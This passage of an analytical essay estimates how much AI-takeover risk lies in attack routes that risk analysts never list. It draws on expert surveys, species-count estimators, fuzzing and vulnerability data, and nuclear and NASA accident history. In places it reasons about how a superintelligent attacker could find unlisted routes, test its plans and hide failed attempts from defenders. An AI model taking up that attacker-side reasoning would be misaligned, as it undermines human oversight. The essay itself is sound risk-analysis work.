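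Carlsmith's adjustment of an extra point or two covers other ways of getting into the situation, such as an accidental deployment, so it is not an estimate of r for a takeover tree. He gives a single probability to his fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI systems will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity. He describes several ways this could happen but does not add up their chances, so the probability already includes methods nobody has thought of.

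In August 2020, a survey asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems that pursued the wrong goals: one system quickly taking over the world, several influence-seeking systems failing catastrophically, and people gradually losing influence to systems that pursued easily measured goals. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also assign some of the probability to "other scenarios".

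Seventy-five researchers replied. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and a mean of about 25%. The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%. Unlike the students, these researchers did not overlook the unlisted possibilities, perhaps because some had particular scenarios in mind. Most of the scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up at the time.

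The survey figure may overstate how much the list left out. Respondents described at least a few of the "other" scenarios as variations on the named ones, the kind of ambiguity that Russo and Kolzow found in fault trees. The figure may also be too low, since all the remaining possibilities shared one label. Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

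In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. He gives 1 in 10 for AI with goals that conflict with humanity's, and 1 in 6 for all risks combined. These are rough personal judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His AI estimate would already cover an unlisted route to an AI takeover, so the 1 in 30 residual can't serve as r either.

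| Estimate | Residual as stated | Share of the total | Condition | What the residual covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1 to 2 percentage points | 17–29% | None; period up to 2070 | Catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit his six premises |
| Survey of researchers | 20% (median), about 25% (mean) | The same | AI has already caused an existential catastrophe | AI catastrophes outside five named scenarios |
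| Ord | About 1 in 30 | About 20% | None; next hundred years | Unforeseen human-made risks |

The shares are surprisingly similar given how different the lists are. They also resemble the 14% to 23% that students and mechanics gave to "all other problems" on the pruned trees, where the expected figures were between 44% and 61%. This could be a coincidence, or people may tend to give a catch-all category a modest share whatever the list contains. If so, the shares would be weak evidence of how much each list omits.

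Among 59 people whose answers to a February 2026 survey are public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Because these estimates cover all routes together, we can't tell from them how much of the risk respondents attributed to routes that nobody has listed.

Unlisted routes' share of the total risk is also easy to confuse with r, their chance of success. In the invented takeover tree, the four listed routes give a total of 6.8%. If unlisted routes made up 20% of a new total, that total would be 8.5% and r would be 1.8%. If r were 50%, unlisted routes would account for about 87% of the total. Anyone who believes that unlisted routes dominate the risk from a superintelligence therefore needs to assign them a much larger share than any in the table, and needs a reason to think that such an attacker would find routes its opponents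 had missed.

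## Estimating unseen routes from recorded ones

An analyst could try to estimate the missing part of a tree from a record of past attacks rather than judge it by feel. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of its animals. If many species appear only once in the sample, many others are probably missing from it, but if every species appears dozens of times, the sample is probably close to complete. Analysts can apply the same reasoning to attack routes with the Good–Turing, Chao and capture–recapture estimators.

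### The share of attacks that use an unseen type

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good–Turing estimator while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose that an invented record contains 100 attacks, sorted by type of route, and that 12 of them used a type that appears nowhere else in the record. If n is the number of attacks and f₁ the number of types that appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attack will use an unseen type is

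f₁ / n = 12 / 100 = 12%.

To see why, imagine removing each of the 100 attacks in turn and looking for its type among the other 99. In 12 cases the type is missing, so the removed attack would have been new to the record. The next attack should be of an unrecorded type about as often.

The estimate assumes that attacks are independent, that the next one comes from the same mix of attackers and targets as the record, and that the record is a fair sample. But a record of detected attacks lacks any type that victims never notice. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate is rough, and another 100 attacks by the same people could easily give 8% or 16%.

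The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides attacks into types. It is zero if every attack goes under one type, and 100% if the types are so detailed that no two attacks share one.

### The number of unseen types

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a minimum for the number of types missing from the record. It uses f₁ and f₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice. If 12 types appear once and 6 appear twice, the number of unseen types, f₀, is at least about

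f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12.

The formula is easiest to derive if attackers use all the rare types equally often. Let λ be the average number of times each rare type appears in a record of this length. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, the numbers of types that appear never, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. In this record, the number of types that appear twice is half the number that appear once, so λ/2 = 1/2 and λ = 1. The number of types that never appear therefore equals the number that appear once, which is 12.

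If attackers use some types less often than others, the true number tends to be higher, so the estimate is a lower bound. The record gives no upper bound. For example, there could be a thousand more types, each used in one attack in a million. Together they would account for only 0.1% of future attacks, and a record of 100 attacks would probably contain none of them.

### A trial on software

Software testers can compare these estimates with what they find later. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on millions of randomly altered inputs to see whether any crash it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that many browsers use to read images. The Chao estimates below are calculated from his counts.

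| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Good–Turing: chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Chao: number of unseen paths | About 1,430 | About 110 |
| New paths found in the rest of the week | About 450 | About 300 |

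The fuzzer found no crashes. Since a path that crashed would have counted as new, Böhme treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. This limit applies to a single input. Although the estimated chance of a new path was only 8 in 10 million per input, the fuzzer tried so many inputs that it found about 300 new paths in the next six days.

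The Chao estimate after 24 hours was about a third of the number of paths found later, which is acceptable for a lower bound. The estimate after 12 hours was about three times the number found in the rest of the week, and Böhme estimated that only 16 paths remained at the end of the week. One likely reason for the overestimate is that the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already led to new paths, so its inputs aren't independent.

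Böhme tested the methods on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that their bias was fairly low and fell as the number of inputs grew. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk from undiscovered bugs. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) warn that such estimators assume inputs are independent and unexplored regions are similarly complex, and that these assumptions may be unreasonable for real programs. They propose a way to check an estimator without knowing the right answer. The same record is grouped into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and 60 minutes, and if the estimate changes much, the estimator is probably unreliable. An analyst could do the same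 with attacks grouped by month and by year.

Böhme's claims cover only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. If a path needed some other input, neither estimator would count it as unseen, because the fuzzer could never have reached it.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Two teams can apply the same method to attack routes, without any record of attacks, by listing routes separately and comparing their lists.

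Suppose that one team lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 10 routes are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 routes, or half. If it found half of all routes, its list of 15 implies a total of 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different routes between them, so about 5 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that all routes are equally easy to find, and that someone can correctly tell when two descriptions refer to the same route. In practice some routes are easier to find than others, and teams with the same training tend to find the same easy ones, so their lists overlap more and look more complete than they are.

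For example, suppose there are really 40 routes, 16 easy and 24 hard. Each team finds 12 easy routes. The first team also finds 8 hard ones, and the second finds 3. If the teams work independently, they should have about 9 easy routes and 1 hard route in common. Their lists would again have 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common, and the formula would again give 30, but 15 routes would be on neither list instead of 5. Adding another hundred routes that neither team could find would not change the lists.

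Teams with different expertise can cause the opposite error. If one team specialises in software and the other in bribery and burglary, their lists might share only 2 routes. The formula would then give a total of 150, even if the two lists together were nearly complete.

### From unseen routes to r

In these examples, Good–Turing gives the share of future attacks that will use an unseen type (12%), Chao gives a minimum number of unseen types (12), and capture–recapture gives the number of routes on neither list (5). To calculate r, the attacker's chance of success by unlisted routes, the analyst also needs to know how likely those routes are to work and how many attempts the attacker can make.

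The table shows r for several chances of success, assuming independent attempts. In the first two columns of results, each attack has a 12% chance of using an unlisted type. In the last column, the attacker knows all five routes that are on neither list and tries each once.

| Chance that an unlisted route works | r after one attack | r after 20 attacks | r if the attacker tries all five routes |
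|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 21% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 97% |

The same estimates are therefore consistent with almost any value of r. Nobody has recorded an attempt by an unseen route, so the record may provide little evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. Using the success rate of listed routes instead could make the estimate too high or too low. Attackers may avoid a route because it seldom works, or because it requires skills that few of them have. An attacker with those skills might find the route very reliable.

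### How often two parties find the same software flaw

Software vulnerabilities provide real data on how often different searchers find the same thing. Governments want to know how often someone else finds a flaw they already know about, because keeping a flaw secret for their own use also leaves their citizens exposed. Two studies in 2017 produced different estimates.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The exploits covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group that the report calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the vulnerabilities other people found and made public. They assumed that the owner of a stockpile of exploits would regularly discard those whose vulnerabilities had become public, and calculated the share lost in each period.

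*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities reported to the makers of four pieces of software. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties reported it. Almost all the flaws were of high or critical severity, though the small OpenSSL sample also included medium ones.

| Study | Sample | Share that another party found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY exploits, over 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
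| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY exploits, over one year | 5.76% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY exploits, over 14 years | About 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, a browser: 1,798 flaws | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, a browser: 472 flaws | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, a phone operating system: 352 flaws | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library: 57 flaws | 3.5% |
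| Herr and colleagues | All four | 12.7% |

Part of the difference comes from the samples. BUSBY's researchers could turn the flaws in its sample into working exploits, and about 60% of those flaws were in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software, and many of the flaws in their sample may have been of little use to an attacker. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private researchers also look for different flaws than public researchers report, and use different methods. Fuzzing, for instance, often finds different flaws than reading code does.

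The two studies also counted different events. A BUSBY flaw counted only if it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted a second report from anyone, including the software's own maker. They could observe a second report only until the flaw was fixed or announced, since people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. They think this probably makes their rates too low.

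Poor records also hide rediscoveries. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. Records can also exaggerate overlap. An earlier version of Herr and colleagues' study counted some flaws as rediscovered when the same person or Google's automated testing system had found them twice. Correcting such errors and adding newly accessible records lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

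The RAND figure of 5.76% depends on how it is calculated. It is the median across separate years, and the yearly rates varied widely. Ablon and Bogart also modeled 127 of the exploits as having a constant risk of disclosure, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. At that risk, about 13.5% of the flaws would become public each year, more than twice the median rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also describes the sample as small and possibly idiosyncratic.

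Under the assumptions of capture–recapture, an overlap of 5.76% would mean that public researchers found only about 6% of all such flaws in a year. Ablon and Bogart are more cautious, and say a small overlap may mean that flaws are either plentiful or very hard to find. They add that even deeply buried flaws could have a high overlap if researchers used the same techniques.

The data from Herr and colleagues suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had two or more duplicate reports. If all flaws were equally easy to find and the reports were independent, a rediscovery rate of 10.8% would imply only about 6%. The figure for Firefox was about 30%, compared with an expected 7%, and for Android it was about 30%, compared with 12%. Reports may also cluster because researchers follow each other's work and look in the same part of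 a program, or because some flaws take longer to fix. Any of these would violate the assumptions of the simple capture–recapture formula.

Neither study measured how often searchers who keep their finds secret discover the same flaws. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to the RAND study in The Intercept (2017). Critics of government stockpiles worry that other states and criminals will find the same flaws and keep them secret, but Ablon and Bogart could count only flaws that became public. An attacker who never reports anything could have found every flaw in BUSBY's stockpile without changing the measured rate.

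Researchers could use the same approach to compare flaws that AI systems find with flaws that people find. Herr and colleagues already counted Google's automated testing system as a separate party when it and an outside researcher found the same flaw in Chrome. For a fair comparison, the AI system and the people would have to search the same version of a program, and the AI system could not have seen the human reports. Overlap could be low because the program has many flaws, or because AI systems and people look in different places. It could be high just because the AI system learned its methods from published human work. In either case, a defender would learn more about an AI attacker's unlisted routes from the flaws that only the AI system found than from the overlap rate.

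### Attackers who are not in the record

All three estimators describe the searchers who produced the data. To see how much this matters, suppose that ordinary criminals carried out 90 of the 100 attacks in the invented record and highly skilled attackers carried out the other 10. Of the 12 attacks whose type appears only once, 4 were by ordinary criminals and 8 by skilled attackers. The chance that an attack uses an unseen type is then about

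4 / 90 = 4% for an ordinary criminal, and

8 / 10 = 80% for a skilled attacker.

The overall figure of 12% is right only if skilled attackers remain a tenth of the total. A defender who expects the next attack to come from a skilled attacker should use a figure closer to 80%, although a sample of ten attacks is too small for a precise estimate.

The record contains no attacks by a superintelligence, so this calculation would be 0 / 0. The analyst would have to assume that a superintelligence chooses among routes the way some group in the record does, even though its greater ability is the reason to expect it to choose differently. More attacks by people would improve estimates of what people will do next, but the analyst would still need this assumption.

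## Allowances for unknown failures in nuclear and space risk analysis

Nobody can check an estimate of r for a superintelligence against past attacks. Engineers' fault trees also miss some failures, but engineers can compare some of their estimates with what happened later. In nuclear power and space flight, accidents have been more frequent than several of these estimates implied, and NASA researchers have worked out how much to add for failures that an analysis misses.

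### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full, detailed calculation of the risk of a reactor accident. It used event trees, which follow an initial fault through the safety systems that might stop it, and fault trees, which trace how those systems could fail. The study put the chance of a core melt at a US reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation.

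The Reactor Safety Study's method was untried. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer wondered before it began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the result. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but found it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees. They said analysts should instead try to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions. The group was not convinced that the study's analysts had done so, and doubted, for example, that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as claimed.

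The group could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Omissions would make it too low, as would the study's weak treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. But the study also gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident and often used cautious regulatory assumptions, which would make the figure too high. The group was sure only that the study had greatly understated its margin of error.

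The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, had also reviewed the study and was more confident in it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. But Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

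In January 1979, the NRC (1979) responded to the review with a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

### Known and unknown omissions

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the NRC's current guidance, divides an analyst's lack of knowledge into three types. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis the *Reactor Safety Study* introduced. An analyst may not know how often a pump fails (parameter uncertainty), how best to represent its failure (model uncertainty), or whether the analysis has left something out (completeness uncertainty).

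Analysts can screen an omission they know about. They first ask whether it could matter to the decision, and then estimate how much it could add to the risk. The estimate can be a deliberately high one, called a bound. If even the bound is too small to affect the decision, they can safely leave the item out. Otherwise, they have to model it or allow for it in some other way. People who build attack trees could do the same with attacks they have ruled out of scope, such as the cooled-memory attack that no single company considers its own problem.

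Analysts can't screen an omission that nobody has recognised, because they have nothing to bound. A draft of the NRC's guidance also mentions an intermediate case, in which analysts have identified a factor but have no agreed method for including it. For completeness uncertainty in general, Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring the plant, feeding back the findings and correcting the problems.

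A fault at the South Texas Project nuclear plant shows how monitoring can work. In December 1995, one of its reactors shut down automatically, and three of the reactor's 57 control rods stopped just short of full insertion. The rods had passed their routine test after the last refuelling. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, explain that fuel assemblies that had already spent time in a reactor were becoming prone to a kind of buckling that engineers had not known to be a problem. The designers had allowed a safety margin, so the rods had gone in far enough to keep the reactor shut down. The plant's engineers found the cause, and the manufacturer changed the design.

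Wortman and colleagues argue that nobody can put a probability on unknown failures in advance. Engineers calculate probabilities from the information available at the time, which can't include undiscovered failures. Anyone who calculates the total risk anyway assumes that no important failure remains undiscovered. Kutej and Rass (2026) similarly treat ignorance as a separate category in their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, where analysts can't meaningfully give even a range.

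This is a good argument against calculating r from the tree, but a weaker one against estimating r from outside it. A record of how often similar systems have surprised their designers can support an estimate for surprises in general, even if nobody can describe the next one. Leaving r out would also have the same effect as setting it to zero.

### Core melts since 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate can be compared with the world's experience of nuclear power. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett count three accidents with core melting by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The result of the comparison depends on which accidents and years are counted. The last row of the table is a further calculation from their figures.

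| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents to 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Only the accident from a known risk | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| The early years of nuclear power | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| All accidents, with Fukushima as three core melts | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |

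Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments, which the study had not included, were a main reason the accident progressed to a core melt. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. On this reading, the study was about right on the failures it listed, but the failures it omitted were twice as frequent. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk was originally 4 to 10 times the study's estimate.

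The upper end of that range is doubtful. The 4,000 reactor-years were chosen because they contain two accidents, which makes the rate look higher. Some people also would not class Fukushima as a known risk, and with only three accidents, reclassifying one changes the result a lot.

Chance could also explain part of the difference. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the probability of three or more would have been about 4%. But the study was about US reactors, and none of those shared Chernobyl's design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the probability of two or more would have been about 17%. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but it can't show by how much.

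### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew for 30 years and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Many of the NASA engineers who designed it in the 1970s distrusted numerical risk analysis. "Statistics don't count for anything," Will Willoughby, the head of reliability and safety during the Apollo programme, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

Several teams estimated the Shuttle's risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) later used what NASA had learned from the accidents and other flights to calculate what the risk had been at various points, beginning with the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues compare her results with the earlier estimates.

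| Year of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA analysis of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full analyses after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | Hamlin's retrospective figure for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

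The estimates from 1995 onwards are for a Shuttle that NASA had already made safer, so only the 1982 and 1983 estimates are directly comparable with 1 in 12. Compared with that figure, the 1982 estimate was at least 80 times too low and the 1983 estimate about three times too low.

The Shuttle's early flights gave little warning. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is

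(11/12)²⁴ = 0.12, or 12%.

If the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 35 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 50%. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were good evidence against a risk of 1 in 5, but fairly weak evidence against 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues attribute part of NASA's underestimate of the risk to overconfidence from these successes.

NASA reduced the Shuttle's risk by about 40% with its redesign after Challenger and by about 35% with its changes after Columbia. Between the two, NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle during launch, which raised the total risk by about 80%. Even a tree that had been adequate until then would have been out of date.

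Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle, but they thought both dangers were much smaller than they were. In an attack tree, the equivalent would be a listed route with too low a value, and a residual branch would be the wrong place to correct it.

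### How NASA's margin works

To see how much these misjudgements mattered, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the Shuttle's risk without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times what such an analysis would have shown.

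Other new rockets also fail more often at first. Across 15 launch systems that had flown at least five times by 1999, 28% of the first five flights failed (21 of 75), compared with about 7% of all launches over the longer term. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that analysts usually model a mature rocket, after testing and flights have removed many early causes of failure. In the four programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined most closely, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers corrected each new problem.

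They use this history to recommend a margin. If k is the risk from known failures and m is the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk, then

total risk = k × (1 + m).

The analyst chooses m by comparing the new system with past ones.

| m | Conditions | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Mature rockets |
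| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | Heavy time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, new technology | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology far beyond past experience | Soyuz and Molniya |

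An m of about 2 can also apply to a rushed system with new technology if its managers put safety first. Organisations with more hierarchical management get a higher m.

Suppose NASA will accept a total risk of 1 in 100 for a new spacecraft, and m is 4. The known risks must then add up to no more than 1 in 500, which leaves 4 in 500 for everything else. Without a margin, analysts could approve a spacecraft with a known risk of 1 in 100 and a total risk of 1 in 20.

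These ratios are rough. The guideline for Delta is 1, although Benjamin and colleagues estimate that it had almost no unknown risk at its first flight, because engineers had already found the faults in its predecessor, Thor. Adding a margin also doesn't correct a poor analysis. Multiplying the 1982 Shuttle estimate by 5 gives 1 in 200 at most, far below 1 in 12, while multiplying the 1983 estimate by 5 gives 1 in 7, which is too high. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict the ratios to full analyses whose results agree with experience of similar systems.

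Setting the allowance for unknown failures as a fixed multiple of the known risk makes sense only if the two risks tend to fall together. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do, because repairs after an accident can prevent other kinds of accident as well. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, which also helped to detect damage from tiny meteoroids. But if engineers fix only one narrow fault, they lower the known risk without lowering the unknown risk. Applying the same multiple would then shrink the allowance without good reason.

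### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A margin for unknown failures corrects an analysis that is otherwise sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The analysts report only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if they are right. Suppose that they put it at one in a billion, that their analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The formula gives

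(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

This is 10,000 times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the analysts refined their figure to one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the risk of disaster from physics experiments. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster, but no argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

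Ord and colleagues use error rates in published research to suggest that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic. A model of retractions in biomedical journals implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Many of these were rounding or copying errors that might not have changed the conclusions, so the 11% figure is a poor measure of how often a whole risk analysis fails.

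They also distinguish between errors in an analysis's theory, its model and its calculations. An attack tree that omits a route has a flawed model even if its arithmetic is perfect, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the missing route.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but point out that if the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never be removed. They reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two analyses each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. The reduction is much smaller if both teams have the same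 blind spot.

Independent evidence can also help estimate how much to doubt a risk estimate. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) tested two statistical methods that combine several sources of evidence while allowing for each to be wrong. The methods typically doubled the ordinary range of uncertainty but raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. Their results usually differed by about a factor of ten, so they are better at showing that a tiny probability is unreliable than at providing a more accurate one.

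The formula matters less if the reported risk is already substantial. In the invented takeover tree, the four listed routes give 6.8%. If the tree had a 10% chance of being seriously incomplete, and the risk were 50% in that case, the total would be

(0.068 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11, or 11%.

But for a takeover tree, 10% is hard to defend, because almost no one believes that such a tree is close to complete. If the chance of serious incompleteness were 90%, the total would be 46%, and nearly all of it would depend on the assumed 50%. Ord and colleagues' formula can't give the 50%, which has to come from an argument about what the attacker could do by the missing routes.

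### From components to attackers

The formula applies to attackers unchanged, since it follows from the rules of probability. Screening known omissions should also work if the analyst bounds what the most capable attacker could do. NASA's margins are much harder to apply to attackers, because they are based on machines that fail by accident.

Unlike a failing component, an attacker can search for routes that the engineers omitted. Fixing the Shuttle's O-rings did not make foam more likely to hit its wing, but an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, as Schneier's safe-breaker turns to threats when bribes become too expensive. Better defences on the listed routes can therefore make an attack by an unlisted route more likely. An attacker may also be able to bring about conditions that would rarely coincide by chance. Engineers may rightly consider a failure remote if it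 needs cold weather, a worn part and a distracted operator, but it becomes much more likely when someone can choose the day, wear down the part and distract the operator.

Engineers also learn from accidents what they have missed. Rockets became safer over dozens of flights because each failure exposed a fault that engineers could correct before the next launch. After a successful takeover, nobody would be able to correct the fault that allowed it. Failed attempts might reveal some unlisted routes, but an attacker, unlike a faulty component, can hide what it tried.

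Most importantly, m comes from comparing early risks with later ones across a series of trials, and there is no such series for takeovers. If an analyst applied NASA's ratios to the 6.8% in the invented tree, the total would be 6.8% with an m of 0, 34% with an m of 4 and 68% with an m of 9. The Shuttle's engineers could look for a similar rocket to help them choose between these values, but an analyst of takeovers has no comparable case.

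## How the residual changes with the attacker's capability

Even without a comparable case, an analyst can use simple assumptions to work out how r would change if the attacker were stronger. The model below is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and real attackers and defenders are far more complicated.

### Routes that only the attacker can find

Suppose every possible route has a difficulty of discovery from 0 to 100, and the analysts and the attacker each have an ability on the same scale. Analysts with an ability of 60 list every route with a difficulty below 60. An attacker with an ability of 40 finds only routes that the tree contains, so r is zero. An attacker with an ability of 90 finds all the listed routes, plus any with a difficulty between 60 and 90.

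For the stronger attacker, r depends on how many routes lie in that band and how likely they are to work. Let λ be the expected number of unlisted routes that the attacker finds, and q the chance that each one works for this attacker. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the expected number of working ones is λq. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance that none of them works is exp(−λq), meaning e (about 2.718) to the power −λq. An attacker that can tell which routes work therefore succeeds with probability

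r = 1 − exp(−λq).

The same formula applies to an attacker that can't tell but can try every route. An attacker that can't tell and gets only one attempt does much worse. It needs to find at least one route and then has to be lucky with the one it picks, so

r = q(1 − exp(−λ)),

which can never exceed q. The table shows both results for q = 10%.

| Expected number of unlisted routes found (λ) | r if the attacker can tell which routes work | r if it picks one route blindly |
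|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |

A long list of mediocre ideas is therefore dangerous mainly in the hands of an attacker that can test them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two plans, of which the attacker can carry out only one. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. An attacker that can't investigate them chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. If it can find out in advance which plans will work, it fails only when neither does, so its chance of success is

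1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72, or 72%.

With ten independent plans at 10% each, the same research would raise the chance from 10% to 65%.

The defender faces the fewest attacks when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then gives up in the 28% of cases where neither would work. Brown and Cox therefore consider the risk to the defender lowest in this case. But every attack that takes place succeeds, and successful attacks are more common than if the attacker had gambled on B.

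It is hard to say how well a superintelligence could test its plans. Trying part of a plan in the real world may alert the defenders, while testing it by calculation does not. Plans that depend on how particular people will react are probably harder to test by calculation than plans that depend on software.

### A condition that every route must meet

The formula changes if all the routes have to satisfy some common condition, or shared bottleneck. Let b be the chance that the attacker gets past it. Then

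r = b(1 − exp(−λq)),

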